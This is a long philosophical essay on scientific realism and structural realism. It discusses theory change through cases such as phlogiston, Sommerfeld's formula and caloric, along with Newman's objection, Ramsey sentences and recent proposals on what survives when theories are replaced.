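Suppose a chemist sees a metal turn to powder when roasted, concludes that it is rich in phlogiston, and predicts that it will form a salt in a suitable acid. The chemist could not reach this prediction just by generalizing from how metals behave in a furnace, so a later theory that makes the same prediction must attribute to the metal a property that links the two reactions. The metals with that property will be the same ones the old chemists called rich in phlogiston. According to Schurz, the property is electropositivity, a readiness to give up electrons. "Releasing phlogiston" corresponds to donating electrons, but "phlogiston" by itself corresponds to nothing, because the predictions came from whole phrases such as "rich in phlogiston."

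Schurz describes what survives as outer structure, meaning the causal relations between a state and what we observe. Outer structure can also include relations between theoretical states, for example that taking up phlogiston is the reverse of releasing it. The phlogiston chemists were wrong about the inner structure, which is what a state consists of.

The theorem does not apply to every theory. In Aristotle's physics each kind of motion has its own cause, so no single description can be used to predict one kind from another. The theorem therefore gives no counterpart for Aristotle's physics in Newton's. One old description can also have several counterparts. Newtonian mass corresponds both to a body's rest mass and to its relativistic mass, which is the rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²). The two are almost equal at everyday speeds but differ significantly at high ones, so it is unclear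 which of them Newton was measuring.

The conclusion also depends on the new theory being at least partly true. If it is, then part of the old theory was true too. To go further, Schurz assumes that an approximately true theory of the world is possible in a language humans could use, even if nobody ever finds it. The successful parts of present theories must then correspond to parts of that ideal theory. He uses this to defend a weak realism without the no-miracles argument. An anti-realist might grant the assumption and still reply that the guaranteed correspondence is fairly weak, since it holds only where the old theory already worked.

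### Sommerfeld's formula

In some cases an equation survives although the theory behind it was badly wrong. In 1887 the American physicist Albert Michelson found that a line in hydrogen's spectrum is really two lines very close together. Bohr's model of 1913, in which the electron circles the nucleus on one of a few permitted orbits, did not account for the split. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld, a physicist in Munich, allowed the orbits to be ellipses. On a long thin ellipse the electron moves fastest near the nucleus, where relativity makes it slightly heavier, and this shifts its energy. To a close approximation he found

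E = −(13.6/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − ¾)]

in electronvolts, where n and k are whole numbers that fix the size and shape of the orbit and α is about 1/137. For n = 2, k can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by about 13 parts in a million. Measurements agreed with him.

Paul Dirac published a quantum theory of the electron in 1928, and within the year Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon had solved it exactly for hydrogen. They got Sommerfeld's formula, but their solution contains no orbits. Where Sommerfeld had k, it has j + ½, and j includes the electron's spin, a property nobody had proposed in 1916. Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, reports that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle, while Erwin Schrödinger thought it a computational accident.

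Schrödinger had reason to think the agreement was an accident. In 1925 he had tried an equation that combined relativity with waves but left out spin, and for n = 2 it makes the gap between the energies 8/3 times as large as Sommerfeld's. So replacing the orbits with waves, which was a step towards the truth, made the prediction worse until physicists also added spin. Sommerfeld had left out both waves and spin, and the two omissions cancelled out. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) compares the case with Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals, which gave roughly the right ratio between how well metals conduct heat and electricity because two errors, each by a factor of about a hundred, offset each other. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) agrees with Schrödinger and traces the agreement to the mathematics of a class of problems that includes hydrogen,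 which would explain the accident but wouldn't make Sommerfeld any more right about the atom.

Vickers, in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, calls this probably the most dramatic historical challenge for realists, though he thinks they can meet it. Sommerfeld was right that hydrogen's energy levels depend on two whole numbers and that relativity contributes to the split. But these truths are not enough to produce the formula, as Schrödinger's failed attempt shows.

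The case is awkward for a structural realist because later physicists kept Sommerfeld's formula exactly, which makes him look more right than he was. Worrall's view would be in trouble if a theory had a striking success and later physicists kept none of its structure, but that didn't happen here. Stemeroff warns against mistaking continuity of symbols for continuity in what they represent, and k is a good example. In 1916 it measured the shape of an orbit, but the j + ½ that replaced it in 1928 depends on the electron's total angular momentum, including spin. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that the formula itself was slightly wrong when they measured a small gap between two levels that should have had the same energy.

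### Kuhn losses

Kuhn held that a new theory seldom does everything its predecessor could, and Post named such failures Kuhn losses. In one of Kuhn's examples, the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain this resemblance, and the loss lasted for about a century. Chemists now explain it by saying that metals hold their outer electrons loosely, a property close to Schurz's counterpart of phlogiston-richness.

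A more familiar example is René Descartes's theory that a whirlpool of fine fluid carries the planets round the sun. It explained why they all travel in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, which Newton's law of gravitation does not. Votsis doesn't count this as a serious loss, because nobody ever detected the fluid and Halley's comet goes round the other way. He distinguishes explanations that people merely found satisfying from those that tests had confirmed, and he thinks it is very hard to find a lost explanation of the second kind.

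The only candidate he discusses is Radder's. Poiseuille's law gives the rate at which a fluid flows smoothly through a tube:

Q = πr⁴P/8ηL

Here r and L are the tube's radius and length, P is the difference in pressure between its ends, and η is the fluid's viscosity. If you double the radius, sixteen times as much fluid flows through. Radder says that nobody can derive the law from the quantum theory of fluids. Votsis replies that nobody has abandoned it, since doctors still use it to calculate blood flow. He therefore accepts that a successful equation can survive without being part of the new theory.

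Stanford's example of lost structure is August Weismann's theory of heredity. Weismann, a nineteenth-century German biologist, thought that parts of the body develop differently because their cells receive different parts of the hereditary material. This is a claim about relations, and biologists dropped it. Votsis answers that it never led to a successful prediction, so a structural realist had no reason to believe it.

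Each answer is reasonable, but together they qualify Votsis's claim so much that a historian would have trouble finding a case that clearly refutes it. He concludes that nearly all the structures responsible for a theory's success survive, whether intact, in a limit that may be partly discontinuous, or independently of any newer theory. He also admits that true ideas can disappear, as the ancient suggestion that heat is motion did for centuries.

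### Do scientists just choose theories that keep the old equations?

A critic can explain all this retention without supposing that any old theory was right about the unobservable world. Physicists reject a proposal if it does not reproduce the old equations where those worked, so the theories they accept do reproduce them. Schrödinger set aside his equation of 1925 largely because it did not give Sommerfeld's formula. (Physicists later found that it describes particles without spin.)

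Votsis concedes that people can keep an idea out of habit, as they did for many centuries with the false principle that a moving body needs a constant push. But he also argues that two structures picked at random would hardly ever share essential features, so the resemblance between old and new theories cannot be an accident. This does not answer the critic, who agrees that the resemblance is no accident but attributes it to how physicists choose theories.

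Frigg and Votsis give a better reply: scientists keep the parts of a theory that have succeeded in tests. Survival is then a result of success and not a separate reason for belief. Schurz's theorem supports them. It shows that if a successor preserves the old theory's predictions, some theoretical correspondence follows, however different the two theories are otherwise. This holds even if scientists don't try to preserve anything else, so retention isn't merely a product of physicists' conservative taste.

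But the theorem also supports the critic's case. If correspondence follows automatically whenever a successor keeps the old predictions, then finding it in the history of science is no extra evidence that the old theory described something real. Darwin and Gordon's result illustrates the same difficulty. They derived Sommerfeld's formula from Dirac's equation without building the formula in or looking for a theory that preserved it. Such unplanned survival ought to impress a critic most, yet the formula survived largely because two mistakes cancelled.

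Selection does not explain Worrall's point that theories found this way go on to make successful new predictions, as general relativity did when it predicted how much the sun bends starlight. An empiricist can again answer that Newton had found real regularities among observable things. On this view, one can forecast with some confidence that later physicists will recover today's well-tested equations as limits, because they will reject theories that do not yield them. Van Fraassen could make that forecast as easily as Worrall. A realist who concludes that the equations also describe relations among unobservable things has to return to the no-miracles argument and explain why a given success was not like Sommerfeld's.

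## What "structure" means, and whether knowing it says anything

Even if a realist has good reason to think that Fresnel was right about some relations among unobservable things, it is unclear what she knows. Structural realists claim no knowledge of the things themselves, and the strictest claim to know only the pattern of the relations. In 1928 Max Newman argued that knowing only this pattern amounts to knowing almost nothing.

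### Structures and isomorphism

Frigg and Votsis set out the definition from set theory that most philosophers in this debate use. A structure is a set of objects together with one or more relations on them. Here a relation is just a list of which objects stand in it, and in what order.

In an office, Ada supervises Ben and Cleo, and Cleo supervises Dov. The objects in this structure are the four people, and the relation is the list (Ada, Ben), (Ada, Cleo), (Cleo, Dov). In a group of four lakes, North Lake drains into East Lake and West Lake, and West Lake drains into South Lake. If we match Ada with North Lake, Ben with East Lake, Cleo with West Lake and Dov with South Lake, then one person supervises another exactly when the first person's lake drains into the second person's. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves every relation in this way, and two structures are isomorphic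 if there is an isomorphism between them.

Someone who knows only this structure knows that one of four things bears some relation to two others, and that one of those two bears the same relation to the fourth, but can't tell whether the things are people or lakes.

An equation also defines a structure. According to Hooke's law, a stretched spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, F = −ks. The corresponding structure is the set of all pairs of numbers in which the second is −k times the first. Anything else that obeys the same equation has the same structure.

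A list of the things a property or relation applies to does not settle what it means. In an example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, the creatures with hearts are also the creatures with kidneys, so two properties with different meanings have the same list. But the list does rule out some meanings. It cannot be the list for "has a pharynx", because some flatworms have a pharynx but no heart or kidneys.

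Frigg and Votsis think it is misleading to summarize epistemic structural realism, as people often do, as the view that we know the relations between unobservable things but not the things themselves. An ordinary realist who says that mercury is denser than iron believes she knows what being denser is. On the strict version of structural realism, she knows only formal facts about the relation, such as that it is transitive (if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, then A bears it to C).

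Bertrand Russell held a view of this kind in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He thought that we are directly aware only of our own perceptions, which physical objects cause. He assumed that different perceptions have different causes, and that the relations between perceptions have the same logical form as the relations between their causes. We could then infer a good deal about the structure of the physical world from the structure of our perceptions, but nothing about what that world is like in itself. Newman made his objection in a review of this book.

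### Newman's objection

Any four objects have a structure isomorphic to that of the office and the lakes. For a teaspoon, the moon, a hat and a shoe, the list (teaspoon, moon), (teaspoon, hat), (hat, shoe) is a relation by the definition, and it gives them this structure. Four objects can fill the four positions in 24 ways, and each way produces a different list, so any four objects have exactly 24 relations with this pattern.

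Now suppose a physicist says that the invisible particles in a sealed box have this structure, without saying what the particles are or what relation she means. If there are four particles, her claim is true, because the required list exists. If there are three or five, it is false, because they can't be matched one to one with four positions. So she has told us only that there are four particles. The same reasoning works for any number of objects and any pattern.

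Newman saw that Russell could avoid the objection by counting only real relations and ignoring those that exist merely as lists. But he thought this distinction required dividing relations into important and trivial ones and treating importance as a basic fact that nobody can analyse further, which he considered absurd.

### Ramsey sentences

Fresnel's theory has more content than the claim about the box, because it has consequences for things we can see. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to remove the names of unobservable things from a theory while keeping such consequences. The American philosopher Grover Maxwell, who coined the term "structural realism" in 1968, used Ramsey's method to say what we can know about the unobservable world. Worrall and his colleague Elie Zahar later adopted the method.

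Here is a theory about an imaginary particle, the zeton, which is too small to see:

- Every stone that makes a counter click contains a zeton.
- Every stone that contains a zeton fogs a photographic plate.

One can build its Ramsey sentence in four steps:

1. Join the sentences with "and", so that the whole theory is a single sentence.
2. Sort the terms. We can observe that a stone makes a counter click or fogs a plate. We cannot observe that something is a zeton, or that a stone contains one.
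3. Replace the unobservable terms with variables. "Is a zeton" becomes "has X", and "contains" becomes "bears R to". The theory now reads: every stone that makes a counter click bears R to something that has X, and every stone that bears R to something that has X fogs a plate.
4. Put "there are a property X and a relation R such that" in front.

In symbols, with s for stones, C for making a counter click and F for fogging a plate, the result is

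∃X ∃R ∀s [(Cs → ∃y(Xy ∧ Rsy)) ∧ (∃y(Xy ∧ Rsy) → Fs)]

The original theory implies this sentence, but not vice versa, since something other than zetons might have the property. Both have the same observable consequences, such as that every stone that makes a counter click also fogs a plate. Anyone who accepts the Ramsey sentence is still committed to something unobservable, but not to zetons in particular. This seems to be what a structural realist needs, because the Ramsey sentence would still be true if physicists later discovered that the stones contain no zetons but something else that has the same effects.

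### Demopoulos and Friedman's version

In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed that Newman's objection also applies to Ramsey sentences. Suppose that every stone that makes a counter click also fogs a plate. Let X be the property of being some particular unobservable thing, which can be anywhere in the universe, and let R be the list that pairs each clicking stone with that thing. Every clicking stone then bears R to something that has X. No other stone does, and all the clicking stones fog plates, so the Ramsey sentence is true even if there is nothing inside the stones.

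So the Ramsey sentence adds almost nothing to the prediction about stones and plates. It adds only that if any stone clicks, at least one unobservable thing exists. If the theory had also included the claim that no two stones share a zeton, its Ramsey sentence would require at least as many unobservable things as clicking stones. In general, a theory's Ramsey sentence adds to its observable content only a claim about how many things exist. Demopoulos and Friedman wrote that on this view "only cardinality questions are open to discovery!", where the cardinality of a set is the number of things in it.

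The exact condition is slightly stronger than this summary suggests. Some interpretation of the theory must make it true, fit all the observable facts and have the right number of unobservable things. Jeffrey Ketland proved the result in this form in 2004. He points out that a theory can fail this condition even if all its observable consequences are true. This happens only if the theory can describe infinitely many things, as most theories that use numbers can.

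This result is a serious problem for Worrall, who wanted to believe more than van Fraassen does, namely that Fresnel was right about something behind the appearances. If Fresnel's Ramsey sentence expresses that belief, Worrall believes only that the theory fits everything observable and that there are enough unobservable things. A constructive empiricist like van Fraassen already believes the first part. Ruyant (2018), in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*, adds that the position then loses the support of the no-miracles argument. Someone who asks why clicking stones always fog plates learns nothing from being told that they do and that there are plenty of unobservable things.

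### Replies to the objection

Ramsey's method as described above removes every term that applies to unobservable things, and some philosophers think it removes too much. Many terms apply to both observable and unobservable things in the same sense. "Smaller than", for example, means the same whether we compare a proton with an atom or a pea with a melon. Pierre Cruse in 2005, and Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi in 2006, argued that a structural realist can keep such terms, which are called mixed predicates.

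In the example, "contains" could be a mixed predicate, since a stone would contain a zeton in the same sense that a box contains a stone. The Ramsey sentence would then be "There is a property X such that every clicking stone contains something that has X, and every stone that contains something that has X fogs a plate." A particle on the far side of the galaxy no longer makes this true, because it isn't inside the stones. If no two stones share their contents, the sentence is true only if every clicking stone fogs a plate and has something unobservable inside it, so it could be false no matter how many unobservable things there are elsewhere.

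According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos answered in 2011 that the new Ramsey sentence is still true as long as something satisfies the original theory, so its content is still the theory's observable content plus a claim about number. In the case of the stones, this seems right only if "there is something inside this stone" counts as observable content, although nobody can see the thing inside. Peter Ainsworth proved a more precise theorem in 2008. If we keep the mixed predicates, the Ramsey sentence does have content about unobservable things, because it specifies which of the familiar properties and relations they have. But it still gives no information about the properties and relations that we never observe, such as being a zeton.

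This reply is an improvement, and it suits Fresnel's case. Words for directions and angles apply both to a beam crossing a table and to vibrations too small to see, so a structural realist who keeps these words can say Fresnel was right that the vibrations are at right angles to the beam. But then she knows more than a pattern, since she knows what "at right angles" means from things she has seen, so the reply avoids triviality by giving up the restriction to pure structure.

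Another reply returns to the escape that Newman rejected. The American philosopher David Lewis held that some properties and relations are natural, meaning roughly that they mark real similarities and differences in the world, while most are arbitrary collections. Being an electron is a good candidate for a natural property, unlike being either a teaspoon or the moon. If the variables in a Ramsey sentence cover only natural properties and relations, an arbitrary list can no longer make it true. The four particles in the box have 24 relations with the required pattern, but if none of them is natural, the physicist's claim is false.

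Melia and Saatsi considered this restriction and several like it, including one to causal relations, and found problems with all of them. One is that scientists have changed their minds about what is natural. Chemists once thought being rich in phlogiston was a natural property. Psillos objects that we cannot tell natural relations from unnatural ones without knowing something about them beyond their structure, so the reply concedes the point at issue. Demopoulos adds that theories also make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that we can understand a theory without first deciding which of its relations are natural.

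The historical objection seems the weakest of these. A structural realist only has to say that some natural property plays the role the theory describes, not which one. If Schurz is right about phlogiston, that claim survived the change of theory, because a readiness to give up electrons plays the role that phlogiston-richness was supposed to play. Psillos's objection is harder to answer. The most likely reason to think the relation is natural is that an arbitrary list could not explain the theory's success, which is the no-miracles argument again. So Newman's objection doesn't refute structural realism, but it shows that the structural realist needs a substantial belief about unobservable relations that she cannot state in purely structural terms.

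In 2001 Worrall and Zahar accepted that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content, but argued that this content is rich enough for a form of realism. Zahar pointed out that a Ramsey sentence implies generalizations, such as "all copper is denser than water", which go beyond any number of reports about particular pieces of copper.

That is true, but Frigg and Votsis find it unconvincing, because a generalization about copper is still a claim about observable things. Van Fraassen's notion of empirical adequacy already covers everything observable, past, present and future. Ruyant makes the same point, and also doubts whether a theory's compact way of summarizing the phenomena survives when scientists replace the theory. If Worrall and Zahar are right about the content of theories, it is hard to see what a structural realist believes that van Fraassen could not also believe.

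### Structure as what exists

In 1998, Ladyman proposed instead that structural realism should be a view about what exists. He pointed out that a Ramsey sentence still refers, indirectly, to the same entities as the original theory. If those entities don't exist, removing their names does not solve the problem Laudan raised. Ladyman developed this ontic version of structural realism with Steven French and later with Don Ross.

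They had another reason for the change, from quantum mechanics. Two electrons in an atom can be in a state in which their spins are opposite, although neither has a definite spin of its own. They may also have the same mass, charge and distribution in space. No property of either electron by itself distinguishes it from the other. But there are two of them, and Simon Saunders argues that this depends on a relation. Each has the opposite spin to the other, and nothing can have the opposite spin to itself. In this case the relation seems at least as basic as the objects.

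Ladyman, French and Ross argue that the structure physicists discover is modal, meaning that it concerns what is possible and what is necessary. It includes laws and causes, so it also covers what would happen if things were different. Newton's explanation of why the moon always shows us the same face is an example, because physicists kept its implications for moons in other orbits as well as for ours.

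Defenders of the ontic version say that Newman's objection does not apply to them, because they deny that a relation is a list. For example, if someone dammed the outlets of North Lake, the other three lakes would lose some of their water. The teaspoon, the moon, the hat and the shoe have a relation with the same pattern, but if the teaspoon vanished, nothing would happen to the moon. So a theory that described how one lake's level depends on another's would be false of the second group, even though the lists match.

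Ruyant argues that this does not avoid the objection. We can restate claims about what is physically necessary as claims about what is true in every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be under the laws of nature. If we treat these worlds as further objects that the theory is about, he thinks the theorem about Ramsey sentences still applies. The modal Ramsey sentence of the zeton theory is then true if, in every such world, a stone that makes a counter click also fogs a plate, and if those worlds contain enough unobservable things.

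Ruyant calls the resulting position modal empiricism. Its supporters go further than constructive empiricists by believing that a theory is right about what we would observe in situations that never arise. The position extends the regularity between clicking and fogging to more cases, but it does not explain why the two go together.

An ontic structural realist could refuse the translation because she thinks a law is more than a list of what happens in each possible world. She then has to treat physical necessity as indefinable in other terms. Frigg and Votsis raise this difficulty for Melia and Saatsi, who also proposed adding necessity to the Ramsey sentence, and say it is unclear how they would justify it. French and Ladyman had argued earlier that Newman's objection arises only if we think of theories as sets of sentences instead of collections of mathematical models. Ainsworth showed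 in 2009 that the objection applies to models too, and French has since acknowledged this.

The best-known objection to the ontic version is that relations need things to relate. Anjan Chakravartty argues that nobody can coherently believe in relations without also believing that some things are related. The objection targets the most radical form of the view, according to which there are no individual objects.

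Some defenders answer that relations may exist in the way Plato thought his Forms did, since we can think about "larger than" without thinking of any particular pair of things. Another possibility is that whatever stands in a relation always turns out to be a structure itself, as an atom turned out to be an arrangement of smaller parts, and that this never ends. Ladyman and Ross take that possibility seriously. Neither answer deals with van Fraassen's complaint that if only structure exists, nothing distinguishes a structure in the physical world from one that exists only in mathematics.

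Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam defend a more moderate version. They accept that relations need objects but deny that the objects need any properties besides their relations to one another. Russell had objected to a similar view of numbers in 1903, arguing that if numbers are anything at all, they must be something in themselves. The two electrons make the moderate view easier to believe, but they have the same mass and charge, so supporters of the view also have to show that mass and charge are relations.

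### Two recent proposals

Some philosophers have tried to say what survives without starting from a theory's equations. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, starts from the differences a theory lets us detect. He considers every region of space and time, such as one room for five minutes, and asks which of a theory's descriptions fit what people could measure there. Two regions belong to the same group if exactly the same descriptions fit both. The theory's empirical structure is this division of regions into groups.

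Two boxes of gas can have the same pressure, volume and temperature while their molecules move differently. Classical thermodynamics groups the boxes together because the same descriptions fit both. Statistical mechanics, which describes the motions of the molecules, separates them. But it never groups together two boxes that thermodynamics separates. In Gyenis's terms, the later theory refines the empirical structure of the earlier one.

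General relativity refines Newton's theory of gravitation in the same way. Both theories can describe the planets over ten years. But Newton's prediction for Mercury's orbit is off by 43 arcseconds a century, which adds up to about 119 degrees over a million years. General relativity can distinguish one million-year period of the solar system from another, but Newton's theory cannot, because none of its descriptions fit the solar system over that long a period.

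Gyenis argues that later physics has always refined earlier physics, and infers that future physics will refine ours. He calls this an optimistic meta-induction. He notes that it is compatible with the pessimistic one, because physicists can keep every distinction they could already draw while changing their minds about what exists. He argues that the historical premise is plausible but does not defend it in detail. He thinks the usual examples of Kuhn losses do not refute it, because they involve lost explanations, not lost predictions.

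Newman's objection does not make this claim trivial, because the groups contain actual regions and whether two regions differ measurably is a matter of fact. But Gyenis avoids the objection by limiting his claim to what we can observe. By his definition, a description can fit a region even if everything it implies about unobservable things there is false. His induction goes beyond present evidence only by forecasting what future physicists will do, and van Fraassen could accept it. Gyenis defends it partly by arguing that physicists would be very unlikely to abandon a theory if that meant losing the ability to tell things apart. This supports the forecast but gives no reason to think that physicists are right about what lies behind the differences.

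In *Cosmology as Representation*, Profumo (2026), a physicist, wants a view that goes further. He starts from the idea that very different models of the universe can fit the same data. He proposes that we believe in whatever all the successful models must share, which he calls informational invariants. These include correlations in the data, facts about which models we can tell apart using the data, and limits on what any observer could learn.

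Profumo's main example is the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe that is slightly stronger in some parts of the sky than in others. Every acceptable model has to reproduce this pattern, though the models disagree about what produced it. The pattern depends on the strength A of the original irregularities and on τ, which measures how much of the radiation scattered on its way to us. Observations determine the combination Ae^(−2τ) precisely, but A and τ much less well. If τ were 0.10 instead of 0.05, for example, A would have to be about 11% larger to give the same combination. Profumo counts it as an invariant that the data fix the combination and not the separate numbers.

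Profumo treats dark matter the same way. Galaxies and galaxy clusters behave as if they contained far more matter than anyone can see. He believes in this pattern of discrepancies, which several independent kinds of observation support, but is agnostic about whether an unknown particle causes it.

Profumo replies to Newman that his own invariants involve definite measured quantities, not just bare patterns, and that any model that gets those quantities wrong fails. This is a good answer, but a Ramsey sentence also keeps its observable terms, and Newman's objection was that it adds hardly anything to them. So the question is what Profumo's invariants add to the data.

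Profumo insists that it adds something to say that two models are indistinguishable or that a limit on information exists, because nobody can observe such facts. But a constructive empiricist can work out from the models' predictions whether certain data could separate them, without believing either model. She can also accept a limit on what observers will ever learn, since that is a claim about future observations. Profumo concedes that his mathematics does not justify realism, and that moving from "every successful model shares this" to "this is real" takes a philosophical argument.

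His view goes beyond van Fraassen's in one respect. Nobody can see microwaves, so on the strict definition of "observable" the background radiation is as unobservable as an electron. If someone believes that the radiation itself varies across the sky, and not just that instruments give certain readings, they believe something about the unobservable world. But this belief is about what the radiation is as well as how it is arranged, and an ordinary scientific realist would defend it in the same way.

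## Picking out in advance which parts of a theory will last

Telling a physicist in 1860 to believe the parts of physics that physicists would still accept a century later would not have helped her decide what to believe. Realists who tell us to believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success face the same difficulty, because their advice is useful only if someone can identify those parts before the next revolution.

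Kitcher compares the modest realist to an author who stands by each main claim in her book but says in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, finds the comparison misleading. By present standards, physicists who believed in the ether made an error closer to a mistaken main thesis than to a misplaced footnote. If present theories might contain errors that large, a realist has to say which claims she still trusts.

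### Tracing a prediction back to its assumptions

Kitcher and Psillos start with a particular success, such as Fresnel's bright spot, and ask which assumptions scientists needed to derive it.

Kitcher contrasts a theory's working posits with its presuppositional posits, which are things that apparently must exist for an explanation to be true but that can be removed without losing any derivation. He puts the ether in the second group. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos objects that Kitcher labels the ether removable only after physicists have removed it. Kitcher also needs to explain how a success can support some of the existence claims an explanation makes and not others.

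Psillos proposes a stricter test. An assumption H is essential to a prediction if two conditions hold:

1. The other assumptions do not yield the prediction without H.
2. No other available assumption, consistent with the others, could replace H and still yield the prediction.

A replacement must have independent motivation. Otherwise one could replace any assumption by writing the prediction into the theory. Newton's claim that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest looks idle on this test, because it is hard to find a prediction that depends on it.

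Psillos expects the essential assumptions to reappear in later theories, sometimes only as limiting cases. His view would be in doubt if an essential assumption turned out to be completely false, and caloric is the example his critics have pressed hardest.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

Caloric was supposedly a weightless fluid that flowed from warm bodies to cold ones. Its particles repelled one another but were attracted to ordinary matter, so a body expanded when it absorbed caloric. Caloric could also be latent, which explained why boiling water takes in heat without getting hotter.

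Newton calculated the speed of sound from air's resistance to compression. He assumed that squeezing air into 1% less space raises its pressure by about 1%, which gives a speed of √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure and ρ the density. For air at freezing point this is about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331. Newton added hypotheses to close the gap, but according to Finn's *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, a gap of almost 20% remained a century and a quarter later. Joseph-Louis Lagrange admitted that he could not explain it.

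Laplace saw that Newton's assumption holds only if the air stays at the same temperature. Compression warms air, and a sound wave compresses it too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. In the caloric theory, according to teaching notes from LSE, compressing air forces latent caloric into a form that a thermometer can detect.

A short derivation shows how much of this Laplace's result requires. Suppose that a little heat enters a fixed amount of gas, changing its pressure by ΔP and its density by Δρ. For small changes,

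heat added = A ΔP + B Δρ

where A and B depend on the state of the gas. If the volume is fixed, warming the gas by one degree raises its pressure by P/T, where T is the absolute temperature, so the heat required is c_v = AP/T. If the pressure is fixed, one degree of warming lowers the density by ρ/T, so the heat required is c_p = −Bρ/T. In a sound wave no heat enters or leaves. A ΔP + B Δρ is then zero, and

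ΔP/Δρ = −B/A = (c_p/c_v) × P/ρ

The speed of sound is the square root of this. For air c_p/c_v is about 1.4, so Newton's figure has to be multiplied by √1.4, or 1.18, which gives 331.

A believer in caloric would add that a gas at a given pressure and density contains a definite total amount of heat, and that A and B describe how this total changes. Physicists now deny that such a total exists, because the gas in an engine can return to its original state after taking in more heat than it gave out. But the derivation uses only small additions of heat, not a total, and assumes nothing about whether heat is a fluid. On the modern account, compression warms air because the molecules rebound faster from whatever is squeezing them, and the same equations follow.

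### Carnot's engines

Carnot argued in 1824 that no engine can get more work out of heat than a reversible one running between the same two temperatures. A reversible engine can run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does. Carnot thought caloric drives an engine by descending from hot to cold, as water drives a mill, and that none of it is used up. Clausius later held that an engine turns some of the heat into work and passes on only the rest.

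A reversible engine running between the boiling and freezing points of water gets about 27 joules of work from 100 joules of heat. Suppose another engine could get 27 joules of work from only 90 joules of heat, and someone used it to drive the reversible engine backwards.

| | On Carnot's account | On Clausius's account |
|---|---|---|
| Rival engine, doing 27 joules of work | Takes 90 from the hot body, gives 90 to the cold | Takes 90 from the hot body, gives 63 to the cold |
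| Reversible engine, driven backwards by that work | Takes 100 from the cold body, gives 100 to the hot | Takes 73 from the cold body, gives 100 to the hot |
| Net result | 10 joules pass from cold to hot | 10 joules pass from cold to hot |

Either way, heat has moved from cold to hot without anyone doing any work. Carnot could object that the heat might then descend again and drive a machine forever, and Clausius that heat never moves from cold to hot by itself. Both conclude that the rival engine is impossible. Carnot was wrong about how much heat the cold body receives, but in this version of the argument his error cancels out. (His own version compares engines that use equal amounts of heat.)

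Psillos (1994) argues in *A Philosophical Study of the Transition from the Caloric Theory of Heat to Thermodynamics* that the laws of calorimetry, Laplace's law for compression without loss of heat, and Carnot's theory of engines did not depend on the assumption that heat is a substance, and that all of them follow from thermodynamics. The basic rule of calorimetry, that a warm body loses as much heat as a cold one gains from it, still holds when no work is done. Physicists gave up the caloric fluid and the principle that heat is never created or destroyed, which is false because friction produces heat, as when someone rubs their hands together.

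A change in theory may look larger than it was because scientists stopped using a word. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, invites readers to imagine that physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether". Chemists kept "atom", which originally meant something that cannot be cut, and people say that chemists learned more about atoms, not that they found atoms don't exist.

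### Did the caloric theorists need the fluid?

Hasok Chang disagrees with Psillos about the history of the caloric theory. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), he argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. He also denies that a belief's survival would show that it is true.

Another of Laplace's derivations supports Chang. Lecture slides from NYU set out how Laplace tried in 1821 to explain the pressure of a gas by the repulsion between caloric particles. If each molecule holds an amount c of free caloric, two molecules repel each other with a force proportional to c², and the pressure is proportional to ρ²c², where ρ is the gas's density. Laplace also argued that the temperature is proportional to ρc². The pressure is then proportional to density times temperature, which is correct. Without the repulsion, the derivation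 gives no pressure at all. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell observed that the hypothesis depended entirely on heat being material.

But the gas laws were already known, so Laplace could have chosen his assumptions to fit them. Whewell remarked that the hypothesis had to be modified to allow for latent heat, and that the additional laws did not provide the confirmation one would expect if it were true. Daniel Bernoulli had also derived the relation between pressure and density from the motion of particles in 1738, so an alternative to the fluid was available. Chang is right that Laplace relied on the fluid in his reasoning, but realists have little reason to count his derivation of the gas laws as a success.

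Psillos's word "available" is harder to apply in Carnot's case. The principle that heat flows only from warm bodies to cold ones was already widely accepted, and it rules out the rival engine without assuming that heat is conserved. Yet in 1849 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, still thought that giving up conservation would mean rebuilding the whole theory of heat. If an alternative is available only once someone has noticed it, conservation was essential to Carnot's result in 1849 but not a year or two later. But if every possible alternative counts as available, nobody could ever establish that an assumption is essential.

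Timothy Lyons thinks realists should have to defend the assumptions scientists actually used, whether or not they could have managed with fewer. By that standard, the historical record looks worse for realism. Kepler thought that the sun pushes the planets around with a force that turns as the sun turns, and he concluded that the sun must spin. Observers of sunspots soon confirmed that it does, but there is no such force. Lyons's standard is clear and anyone can apply it in advance, but it may be unfair to realists. Under it, they cannot say that an argument contained more than it needed, although the two caloric derivations show that arguments sometimes do.

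Psillos also tries to avoid relying on hindsight by looking at what scientists believed at the time. He claims that Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot believed the parts of their theory that produced results and were suspicious of caloric, the material fluid. Stanford replies by quoting Lavoisier, who wrote in 1785 that one can hardly think about the phenomena of heat without admitting a special fluid, and who said much the same in a later textbook. In both places Lavoisier adds "whatever it is" when he names the fluid. He seems to have been open-minded about what kind of substance caloric was, but fairly sure that it was a substance.

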